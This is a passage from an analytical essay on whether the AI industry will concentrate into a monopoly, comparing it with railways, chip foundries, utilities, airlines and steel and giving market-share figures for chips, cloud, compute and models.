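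The argument is strongest for mathematics and code, where software can check an answer, and weaker for work that people must judge. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands, and they can't rule out that user data will matter again for tasks like this. A newcomer may no longer need millions of users, but it must pay for engineers to build reinforcement learning environments and for compute to run the model's attempts.

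They also point out that models differ. Some people find Claude's manner less irritating than ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. Customers may keep paying for both, which would prevent either seller from taking the whole market.

### Whether some market power is useful

Even if AI became a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise governments to do nothing about it for now. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. In Aghion and Howitt's model, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from what they invent, which is also the idea behind patents.

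For AI, this suggests that about four frontier companies might be close to the ideal number. Each earns high profits until followers compete them away, and then it has to invent something new. Regulating prices as governments do for utilities would interrupt this cycle and require officials to guess which research will succeed, when even experts disagree.

This argument is about whether concentration does harm, not how much concentration to expect. It also depends on followers moving at the right speed. Customers overpay for years if followers are too slow, but if they are too fast, investors in the frontier never get their money back, and eventually there may be nothing new to follow. Goldstein and Salib don't estimate what the right speed is.

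### Evans on commodities

Evans reaches a similar forecast by asking why earlier technology companies were so hard to dislodge. Developers had to write for Windows because it had nearly all the users, and users bought Windows because it had nearly all the programs. Competitors could not break that loop, however much money they spent. He sees nothing like it in AI, where about half a dozen organisations have models of similar ability and overtake one another every few weeks. Developers who build a product on a model access the model over the internet, and their customers do not know or care which one it is.

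He holds this view despite ChatGPT's size. It had 800 to 900 million weekly users when he wrote, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. The app can remember things about a user, which makes leaving less attractive, but this is a switching cost rather than a network effect because users don't benefit from what ChatGPT remembers about other people.

So Evans expects models to become commodities, products so similar that buyers choose on price. In his slides, he compares models to mobile networks. Mobile data traffic has grown enormously and the networks are a trillion-dollar industry, but other companies built the services people use on their phones and took most of the value. AI companies can charge high prices in 2026 because demand exceeds supply, but he thinks they are unlikely to keep that pricing power. He calls this thesis provisional. A model that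 learned continuously from its users could create a network effect, he says, and exclusive data might also give one company a lasting advantage.

Evans disagrees with Goldstein and Salib about how similar AI models are. If the models are interchangeable, prices should fall towards marginal cost. If they differ in ways customers care about, each seller keeps some control over its prices. Neither case leads to monopoly, but AI companies would make far more money if their models differ.

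A commodity market can still favour the companies that dominate the internet. Evans says that when products are hard to tell apart, competition shifts to brand and distribution, and he cites the rapid gains of Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Microsoft used its distribution in the same way against Netscape, the early web browser. Khan makes a very similar point about Chrome and search. Cheap, similar models could therefore help Google more than a newcomer.

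AI companies can also try to move beyond selling models as a commodity. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, agree that competition will probably push the price of using a model towards its marginal cost. They therefore expect the companies to move into applications and embed themselves in their customers' operations, where they can reduce competition by building up switching costs.

### The Open Weights letter

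In an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a large part of the technology industry asked the US government to protect open-weight models, one source of this competition. Fortune (2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft as the letter's leaders. Washington was then discussing a ban on Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter while arguing against a ban, according to another Fortune report (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent open-weight models from being restricted in the name of safety.

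The letter says that open models create rivalry among developers and also in cloud computing, chips and applications, and that they protect customers from dependence on one supplier. It makes four requests:

- Give start-ups and researchers more access to compute.
- Invest in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models.
- Avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.
- Don't treat distillation as theft in general, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

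The last two would protect fast following. The letter admits that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but argues that defenders need capable models too and that outsiders can find faults in open ones.

About 25 companies signed at first, according to Park (2026) in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*. "The two biggest" are OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories, including Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI. Microsoft's August list also includes Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

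Many signatories stand to gain from what they ask for. Models and compute are complements, like cars and petrol. People use them together, so making one cheaper raises demand for the other. A free model still needs chips, which Nvidia sells, and most users will run it in a data centre, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out. Application companies such as Replit and Perplexity get cheaper models and more bargaining power with suppliers of closed ones. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, where Evans was once a partner, own shares in companies that would benefit. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it mostly sells closed models.

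This suggests that the largest chip and cloud companies don't see open models as a threat to their own positions, though the letter could still be right about competition between models. If governments pay for more access to compute, much of the money will probably go to signatories. The letter includes no proposal that would directly weaken those companies, such as rules separating cloud services from applications.

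It also uses the internet's history selectively. Its main precedent is open-source software, which it says supports most of the internet and the systems of the world's largest technology companies. That is true, but those companies grew dominant while using it. Sernau's memo had described how Google strengthened its own position by giving away Android and Chrome while owning the platforms where other people innovated.

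### What they concede about chips and cloud

Goldstein and Salib call the markets for chips and cloud computing substantially more concentrated than the market for models, citing TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. They don't predict whether this concentration will last. Nvidia's margins remain high, but AMD, Intel and Google are trying to enter its market.

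They also accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could take the profits that model developers lose to competition. In their scenario, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue by 2045 and keep only 1% of it as profit. Customers would benefit from the low prices, unless a dominant chip supplier raised its own prices to absorb the difference. However fiercely the four companies competed, the market would still be concentrated by number of sellers, and their models would be doing about 6% of the world economy's work.

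Evans concedes more about the models themselves. He compares them with chip manufacturing, where each transistor keeps getting cheaper while the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, and now TSMC is almost the only one. If the cost of building a frontier model grows faster than the market for models, fewer companies will be able to afford one, even as each answer gets cheaper. This is a real possibility, given that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend about $700 billion between them in 2026, according to his May slides.

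He replies that control of one layer doesn't necessarily give control of the next. TSMC has close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips, yet it has little say over which apps people use. The comparison is weaker for the big cloud companies because, unlike a company that only makes chips, they compete with their own customers.

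## The case for comparing AI with railways, chips and utilities instead

Evans compares AI models with mobile networks and chip factories because he thinks the models lack what made the internet's platforms strong. Other writers compare them with railways, power companies, airlines and steel mills, usually because of the cost of entry. A student could start Facebook in a dormitory, as Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* points out, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. An industry that requires so much spending before it has customers might develop more like railways than like websites.

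This contrast holds for websites, but the internet's infrastructure was expensive too. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the 1990s to lay the cables that carried internet traffic, and many of them went bankrupt. Comparing AI with railways rather than the internet is therefore partly a choice to look at infrastructure instead of applications.

### Railways and the mergers after a bust

The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centres between 2025 and 2032, Prospect reports. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for American railways between 1870 and 1890. The AI figure is a forecast based on a guess that developers will finish about 55% of their projects. Railway spending went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million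 a year, nearly 5% of GDP.

American railway companies borrowed to build lines ahead of demand, each hoping to capture a market first. Once they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed, according to EconoFact. According to Digital Tonto's *AI is booming and the bust could be even bigger*, hundreds more failed after the panic of 1893, which created an opening for financiers such as J.P. Morgan. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A few large regional monopolies also emerged in Britain, after Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of railway between 1844 and 1847 and the bubble collapsed, according to Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard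 Oil* (2026).

*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a railway-style bust could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever* (Blakeley, 2026) also predicts that a bust would concentrate power in the largest companies. Companies could gain power this way just by surviving a few bad years that ruin others, even without network effects, lock-in or a better model. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta earn large profits from older businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on investors.

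The large companies may be less safe than this suggests. Investors used to be reassured that those four paid for much of the construction out of profits, but they have issued more than $200 billion in bonds in 2026, according to Prospect. Krugman reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, have fallen 27% from their peak, though he doesn't claim to know whether a bust has begun.

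The telecoms bust is a closer precedent than the railways, and it supports Wheeler only in part. In *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, Onwurah (2026) recalls the bust from her time as an engineer at a telecoms company that failed. WorldCom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy, and Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their stock value. Microsoft, Google and Amazon then bought potential competitors and grew. But those three mostly used the cables rather than building them, and the companies that had built them suffered most. In AI, the same three companies are doing much of the building. If the price of computing fell by 96%, as the price of capacity between New York and London did, the builders would take the loss and their customers would gain.

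Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doubts that customers would gain much from an AI bust. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s, and much of the fibre from the 1990s still carries traffic, but he gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre would get old chips, and only a company with a lot of cash could keep replacing them. His estimate may be too short, and the buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips. The chips' lifespan still matters for policy, because *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes a public cloud made from stranded data centres, which would work better if their chips were still good. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains that federally funded research centres would buy the data centres.

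The railway comparison fits worst on geography. A farmer with one railway nearby had to pay what it charged, so a company could be small by national standards and still have a local monopoly. An AI customer can reach any model over the internet from almost anywhere. Mergers would have to remove nearly all the suppliers in the world, or at least all those a government allows, to make customers as dependent as that farmer was.

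### Chip factories and the rising cost of the frontier

Chip manufacturing is a better comparison for an industry whose leaders have to keep spending more. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay the blogger tmychow wrote around the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, argues that performance depends mainly on computing power, so each new generation costs more and fewer companies can pay for it. The essay uses the comparison with chip manufacturing to criticise investors who back five or more AI developers at once. In its view, these investors either expect several winners or can't decide which company will win.

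A leading chip factory cost around $4 million in the late 1960s and costs about $20 billion now. The cost has doubled roughly every four and a half years, without adjusting for inflation. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the 130-nanometre generation of chips, but in 2020 only three could make the 7-nanometre generation. According to tmychow, TSMC is now alone at the frontier, with about 67% of the market.

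Applying the same logic to AI, tmychow estimated that a training run in 2028 would need a data centre costing between $152 billion and $304 billion. Even the lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year's free cash flow. This part of the argument has held up poorly, because the four big American companies plan to spend an average of about $175 billion each in 2026, although that money also pays for serving customers. So far the richest companies have been able to afford the expense, but other companies can't.

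The essay also considers why several AI companies might survive, using the example of proprietary trading, in which firms trade with their own money. Different firms dominate different markets because each keeps its methods secret, with contracts that can bar a departing employee from competing for three years. Some advantages are also not worth copying. Only three main groups own the microwave links that carry prices fastest between Chicago and New Jersey, because the profit from being fastest is limited. AI developers have tried to specialise similarly, for instance in business search or very long documents. But California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, and more computing power tends to improve a model at everything, so tmychow expects these specialities to disappear.

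The lead changes hands more slowly in chipmaking than in AI. Intel reached 80–90% of the market for PC processors within a decade of IBM choosing its design. AMD won back a quarter of the market in the mid-2000s but lost it again, and Intel's monopoly broke only after the company had stagnated for a decade. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the median model to reach the five most used stayed there for three weeks. OpenRouter's users are probably unusually willing to switch, but the contrast is still very large.

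A more basic doubt is how much followers would limit a leading AI developer. Many companies can make older kinds of chips, just as many developers can match last year's models, so cheap imitation and a monopoly at the frontier can exist together. The size of the leader's market depends on how much of the demand is for the best product. It could be small if most work needs only an older model, but if customers insist on the newest one, as makers of expensive phones do with chips, the leader could resemble TSMC.

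### Electricity and the regulated monopoly

In a remark that Evans quotes in his slides, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, imagines a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it from his company on a meter. The comparison fits how AI companies charge and the wide range of things people do with AI.

The history of electricity is less attractive for a seller. At first, many small companies generated power, often several in one city, and then they combined. Samuel Insull assembled a utility empire in the 1920s that collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the remaining combinations. By the 1940s, Kshirsagar writes, Americans accepted electricity supply as a natural monopoly that governments should own or regulate, and regional monopolies sold power at rates that officials approved.

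Kshirsagar thinks these monopolies did less harm than their market share implies. Cheap electric motors let manufacturers rearrange their factories and produce much more. The utilities could not take those gains because they charged by the kilowatt-hour whatever a factory made, could not see which processes were most valuable, and did not know how to run factories. Railways faced similar limits with farms. But an AI company that also owns a cloud service can see which applications customers use heavily, and it may already sell a competing one.

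He also thinks that charging by the token lets AI providers take more of the gains from their customers' success. This argument seems weaker, since electricity companies also charged by the unit. A provider can take a growing share of a customer's profits only if the customer has no cheaper supplier, and the price cuts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many customers have one. Competition could cap AI prices as regulation capped electricity prices.

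AI also lacks a utility's physical network. Running two sets of power lines down every street would be wasteful, but a second AI company can reach customers over the connections they already have. That removes one of the best reasons for granting a monopoly, though there is still a case for borrowing some of the rules that utilities follow. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model providers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality. Ramzanali (2026) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* that telecoms companies have had to treat similar customers alike for nearly two centuries. Neither rule requires officials to set prices or choose a single supplier.

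Where governments accepted a regulated monopoly, the results were mixed. According to Third Bit, AT&T's Bell Labs produced the transistor, the laser and the Unix operating system, but the company held back both competition in long-distance calls and technologies that threatened its main business.

### Mobile networks and airlines

Evans supports this comparison by arguing that mobile operators built the networks but other companies took most of the value. By his figures, the whole telecoms industry spends about $300 billion a year worldwide on capital investment. He also compares pricing. In 2010, operators had more demand for data than they could serve, and their prices had little to do with what the data was worth to customers. They eventually settled on monthly bundles with a data limit, and phones moved some of their traffic to wifi. Evans sees AI companies in the same position in 2026,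 with tokens in place of data and models on people's own devices in place of wifi.

Most countries ended up with a few national mobile operators. The United States went from four to three in 2020, when T-Mobile merged with Sprint. One reason these oligopolies are fairly stable is that operators need radio spectrum, which governments license in limited amounts, country by country. AI developers don't need spectrum and can serve many countries from the same data centres, so AI could end up with three or four suppliers worldwide rather than three or four in each country. Mobile operators also had little success with their own applications, while AI developers already sell popular ones.

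High fixed costs need not bring high profits, as airlines show. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia observed that computing on AI chips is becoming a commodity sold by the hour. He argued that without a monopoly or oligopoly, competition in such a business usually pushes prices down to marginal cost, as it does for airlines. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* extends the comparison to AI models. It reports that the world's airlines earned a total of $36 billion between 1945 and 2000, a net margin of 0.8%, and lost more than that in the following decade.

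An idle hour on a chip, like an empty seat on a plane that has left, can no longer be sold, so AI companies and airlines both have a reason to accept almost any price above the cost of serving one more customer. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes developers with very similar models offering discounts of as much as 75%. It interprets the discounts as a bet that the price war will leave few enough companies to charge monopoly prices, as happened in search and social media. Airlines have had price wars for decades, and none has left an airline able to charge monopoly prices.

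But the 0.8% figure doesn't isolate the effect of competition. For much of that period governments controlled fares and routes, and many owned their national airline and kept it flying at a loss. After the United States stopped controlling fares in 1978, mergers eventually left four airlines with most domestic passengers. An AI market could similarly have few sellers and poor profits. Airlines also fly much the same aircraft as their rivals, whereas an AI company can still build a better model than anyone else and charge more for it, at least for a while.

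### Steel mini-mills and entry from below

Dubach's main comparison is with steel, and it is about who wins and not only about how much they earn. Traditional steelmakers made metal from ore in huge integrated plants. In the mid-1960s, small companies began using electric furnaces in what became known as mini-mills. They started with rebar, the cheap rods that reinforce concrete. Nucor built its first mill for $6 million, when an integrated plant cost $500 million or more. (Dubach also puts a mini-mill's capital cost at a fifth to a seventh of an integrated plant's. Both can be right only if the large plant made far more steel, so the lower ratio gives a better idea of the advantage.)

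Large companies such as U.S. Steel gave up rebar because it earned them little. Dropping it raised their average profits, and the mini-mills moved on to structural steel and then sheet metal. The American steel industry lost $3.38 billion in 1982. Nucor became the country's largest steelmaker, and Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in 2025. The management scholar Clayton Christensen made this a standard example of disruption, in which established companies fail by serving their best customers well.

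In Dubach's version, the makers of cheap open-weight models are the mini-mills. Alibaba charged $0.10 per million input tokens for one of its Qwen 3.5 models in early 2026, compared with $3.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. He describes the performance as comparable, but the evidence for Qwen comes from selected tests that Alibaba ran itself.

The parallel with steel mini-mills explains how a weaker product can ruin a stronger competitor, which the internet's history doesn't explain nearly as well. The parallel is limited because sheet steel stayed roughly the same while the mini-mills learned to make it. Leading AI developers keep improving their models, so followers can reach the quality that customers wanted last year and still be behind. Mini-mills also depended on the integrated plants, which had originally made much of the steel they melted as scrap. AI followers that use distillation depend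 on the leaders' models in a similar way, except that an AI developer can try to stop others from using its output.

Dubach expects the profits to go to chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that build products on top of models. He considers two exceptions to his rule. Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached an operating margin of 39.5%, and Apple takes most of the profit in smartphones with about a fifth of the sales. Both made it expensive for customers to leave, and he doesn't think a company that sells only models can do the same.

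### Telegraph cables and nuclear technology

The question in each of these industries is how many companies will remain. Reddy asks which country will control the network, and compares AI with Britain's undersea telegraph cables. Britain linked its empire with the All-Red Line, a cable system that came ashore on British territory wherever possible. A Pacific cable completed the system in 1902. In August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced German messages onto routes where it could read, censor or block them.

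According to Reddy, AI also has high fixed costs, scarce inputs and rules that the owner can change without a treaty. A country that relied on American or Chinese models could have its access restricted in a dispute, even if a dozen American or Chinese companies competed to sell them. The number of companies would then be a poor measure of power.

Britain's advantage faded as radio offered another way to send messages and rival powers laid their own cables. Substitutes may come sooner in AI. A government can download an open-weight model before a dispute begins and keep running it, which nobody could do with a cable. The government still needs chips, though, and a supplier can refuse to sell it new ones. Reddy also says AI has strong network effects, but for models this is one of the more doubtful parts of the comparison.

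The state was even more involved in nuclear technology, which it controlled from the start. The US government built the first bombs through the Manhattan Project, kept control of nuclear material in 1946, and let private companies own reactors under licence from 1954. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. AI resembles nuclear technology in its military importance but not in its ownership. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Be Transformational and Still Be a Bubble* (2026) puts expected AI investment orders of magnitude above the cost of the Manhattan Project and notes that private shareholders and lenders are paying for all of it. Governments can also track uranium far more easily than copies of a model file.

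### The range of outcomes

The comparison with leading-edge chips suggests that AI will become a monopoly, while mobile networks and American railways after the mergers suggest a stable oligopoly. Electricity became a set of regulated monopolies, and airlines and steel suggest a commodity with low margins. These outcomes can overlap, because the number of sellers and the profit they make can vary separately. TSMC dominates its market and is very profitable, but airlines can merge until only a few are left and still struggle to make money.

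tmychow argues that the outcome for models depends on technical progress. If capabilities stop improving, open models catch up and the profits go to consumer products, perhaps to a single one, as in web search. If progress slows and comes from separate research bets, several developers could each keep a speciality. If more computing power keeps producing better models, only a few developers will be able to pay for it. Even then, because following the leaders is cheap, companies that drop out of the race may still sell models good enough to hold down the leaders' prices.

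Economics alone won't produce a regulated utility. The United States passed its first federal law on railway rates in 1887, but Kshirsagar writes that the law took nearly two decades to become effective, and most of the mergers had happened by then. Different parts of AI could also follow different industries. Chip manufacturing could remain close to a monopoly and cloud computing an oligopoly, while models become a commodity that earns very little.

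## How concentrated AI is now, layer by layer

In late 2026, some layers of the AI industry are much more concentrated than others. One company earns nearly three-quarters of the revenue from making chips that other firms design, and three companies receive about three-fifths of what businesses spend on cloud computing. But a new frontier model takes the lead every couple of months.

### Chips

Nvidia and most other chip designers hire foundries, which are factories that make chips to order. TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. Counterpoint Research estimates TSMC's share at 73% in the first quarter, up from 69% at the end of 2024.

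These shares include cheap chips for televisions and notebooks, so they understate TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs. In the third quarter, processes of 7 nanometres and finer brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If the proportion was similar a quarter earlier, TSMC would have had over 80% of the three companies' advanced sales, even if everything Samsung and SMIC made had been that advanced.

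TSMC isn't quite alone at the frontier, although tmychow claimed it was. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those devices were the two companies' own processors, so they are weaker evidence that an outside designer could switch to Intel or Samsung.

Nvidia leads in designing accelerators, the chips that do AI's calculations, but Google's in-house chips limit Nvidia's share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates in *Who owns the world’s compute?* that Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that its own chips provide about three-quarters of that. Google's designs therefore make up about 19% of the total, leaving at most about 81% for Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together.

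Nvidia also has few large buyers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers brought in about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Several of these customers also design chips, which gives them some bargaining power.

### One measure of concentration

Economists often sum up a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

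HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

The index depends heavily on how the market is defined, even when the same companies sell the same products. If four companies sell equal amounts of access to frontier models, their market scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. But if many customers would accept a cheaper model, the market also includes the suppliers of those models. If 50 small suppliers each have 1% of this wider market and the four companies split the other half equally, the index falls to 4 × 12.5² + 50 × 1² = 675. If only one of the four can do a particular customer's work, that customer faces a monopoly,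 with a score of 10,000.

How concentrated chip foundries appear depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's five largest shares give a concentration index of about 5,350, equivalent to fewer than two equal firms. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research company IDC, forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in 2026. This is lower than TrendForce's figure because IDC's market, which it calls Foundry 2.0, also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. TSMC alone adds about 5,256 points to the index in the narrow market and 1,936 in the wide one. The narrow market is the better guide for a company like Nvidia, which can't have its chips made in a factory that makes chips only for its owner.

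### Cloud and computing power

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026) explains that Synergy counts rented computing, the software platforms that run on it, and private clouds that a supplier hosts for a customer. AI services account for about a third of the total.

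The three companies' combined share of 61% is slightly lower than a year earlier and matches Synergy Research Group's figure for 2023. CRN reported 67% for the second quarter of 2026, but that figure probably covers a different market, since the three are unlikely to have lost six percentage points in three months.

The nine largest market shares give a concentration index of about 1,350, the same as seven or eight firms of equal size would. The index for the top five alone fell from 1,435 to 1,325 in a year because Amazon lost share, even though Google gained three points.

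Some of the gains went to newcomers. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has about 3% of the market, while Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have 2% each. Anthropic's share is a slightly misleading sign of competition because the models it sells access to run mostly on other companies' hardware, so a customer who moves spending from Amazon to Anthropic may still be paying Amazon indirectly. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow.

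Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Real performance varies with the task, and the data miss some owners and end before SpaceX started its cloud business. This trend differs from the one in cloud spending partly because Meta owns a great many chips but isn't among the leading cloud sellers.

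The owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
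| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI was using nearly three times as much as SpaceXAI, a big gap but much smaller than TSMC's lead over Samsung. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so two of the top three users depend on competitors.

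Most AI compute still goes to users other than the leading developers, but Epoch AI suggests that those developers could take a much larger share within a few years. The supply of AI compute would then limit their growth more directly, and a rival would have less spare capacity to rent.

New construction is also concentrated in a few companies. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total, $720–740 billion, includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. SpaceX plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026, about half as much as Microsoft, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

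According to the same report, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations by $45.2 billion. Microsoft was the only one of the four biggest spenders with money left over.

### Models

Revenue is the natural measure of market share among model developers, but the available figures are poor. Companies usually quote a run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. These numbers are unaudited, and in a fast-growing business they soon go out of date. The $25 billion run rate that OpenAI reportedly passed in March 2026 has both problems.

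Developers also count revenue differently when another company sells a product that runs on their models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic records all the revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the seller a cut. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Comparing the two companies' pre-2026 run rates would therefore overstate Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI's.

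Performance is easier to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026 the top model had changed another 17 times, and the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

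Those changes were between models, often from the same company. Globaia, a site that displays the index, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023. If both counts use the same records, at least five of the 17 new leaders came from the company that already held first place. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, begins with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. The record passed to a new model four times but to a different company only twice.

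Some of the leads were also too small to measure reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a 90% range of 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 took the record with 147.1, within that range. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, by 161 to 160. The record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead equals less than four weeks of progress.

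DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, takes the narrowing gap as a sign that AI is not a winner-take-all market. He reasons that if the top model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26% to 6%, models are becoming commodities, and the money will go to whoever applies them to customers' own data. The percentages mean little, because the index has no natural zero. DeLong's broader point agrees with Evans, but small performance gaps between models don't imply that many companies sell them.

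### Why a few companies can keep trading the lead

The lead can change often among a few companies because turnover depends as much on how often each company releases a model as on how many companies compete. If four companies each release a new frontier model every six to nine months, the interval Evans gives, and their releases are evenly spaced and each sets a record, the lead changes every six and a half to ten weeks. The actual median time between changes, seven weeks, fits that range. Two companies that each released a record-setting model every 14 weeks, evenly spaced, would also produce a seven-week median.

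Real releases are less regular, and some don't reach first place. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered a different index in second place in late 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Losing first place also does limited damage to a developer, which keeps its engineers, its compute contracts and most of its customers and can try again with the next model. The same few companies can therefore overtake one another for years without any of them leaving the market. MySpace found it harder to recover once users began to leave, because each departure made the site less useful to those who remained.

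Customers benefit from this rivalry even if no new company joins it, but new entrants matter more for forecasting who will control AI. At least one has emerged since ChatGPT. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by 2025 it was among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates. He was already one of the world's richest people, though, so xAI's success is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

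### Applications

Among general-purpose assistants, Google's Gemini app has 1 billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's products have around 1 billion, according to Epoch AI. These figures can't be used to calculate market shares, because many people use both and companies may count either monthly or weekly users.

The numbers still rule out a monopoly on users, and they fit Khan's argument about Google's advantage in distribution. But Gemini's users haven't yet made it as profitable as search. According to Finance.ua, Google's management has admitted that AI answers and Gemini earn less advertising revenue than ordinary search links.

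Applications for coding, legal research and customer service are separate markets, and each could have a different leader. A company with a billion casual users might have few law firms as customers.

### The internet at the same age

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI as a mass-market business turned four in late 2026. The internet as a business was about that age in 1999, four years after commercial carriers took over from the US government's main network. Yahoo, AOL, Lycos, Excite and AltaVista were then among the leading websites and search services. Google was a year old, and Facebook didn't exist until 2004. Yahoo and AOL later shrank, and Lycos, Excite and AltaVista almost disappeared.

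This history suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may not still lead in 2040. It gives little reason to expect AI to stay competitive, though, because the companies that replaced the leaders of 1999 became far more dominant. There were many search engines that year, and an observer might have predicted that the market would stay open. Having several strong AI developers four years after ChatGPT is therefore compatible with either continued competition or consolidation.

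The list of faded companies also leaves out companies that lasted. Amazon was a leading online shop in 1999 and still is. Cisco led the market for routers, which direct internet traffic, and remains one of the largest suppliers. In AI, the companies that own most of the compute are older and richer than the developers that rent it, so the developers seem more likely to fade than Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

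It is also unclear when to start counting. Counting from 1993, when the web's software entered the public domain, would make 1997 the year to compare. Counting AI from 2020 instead, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, would make it six years old rather than four, and the comparison would be with the internet of 2001, after the dot-com crash had begun. No good measure of concentration exists for any of those years, since the traffic data of Labovitz and colleagues begin in 2007. The comparison therefore depends on which companies people remember, and they are more likely to remember famous failures than small firms that never led anything.

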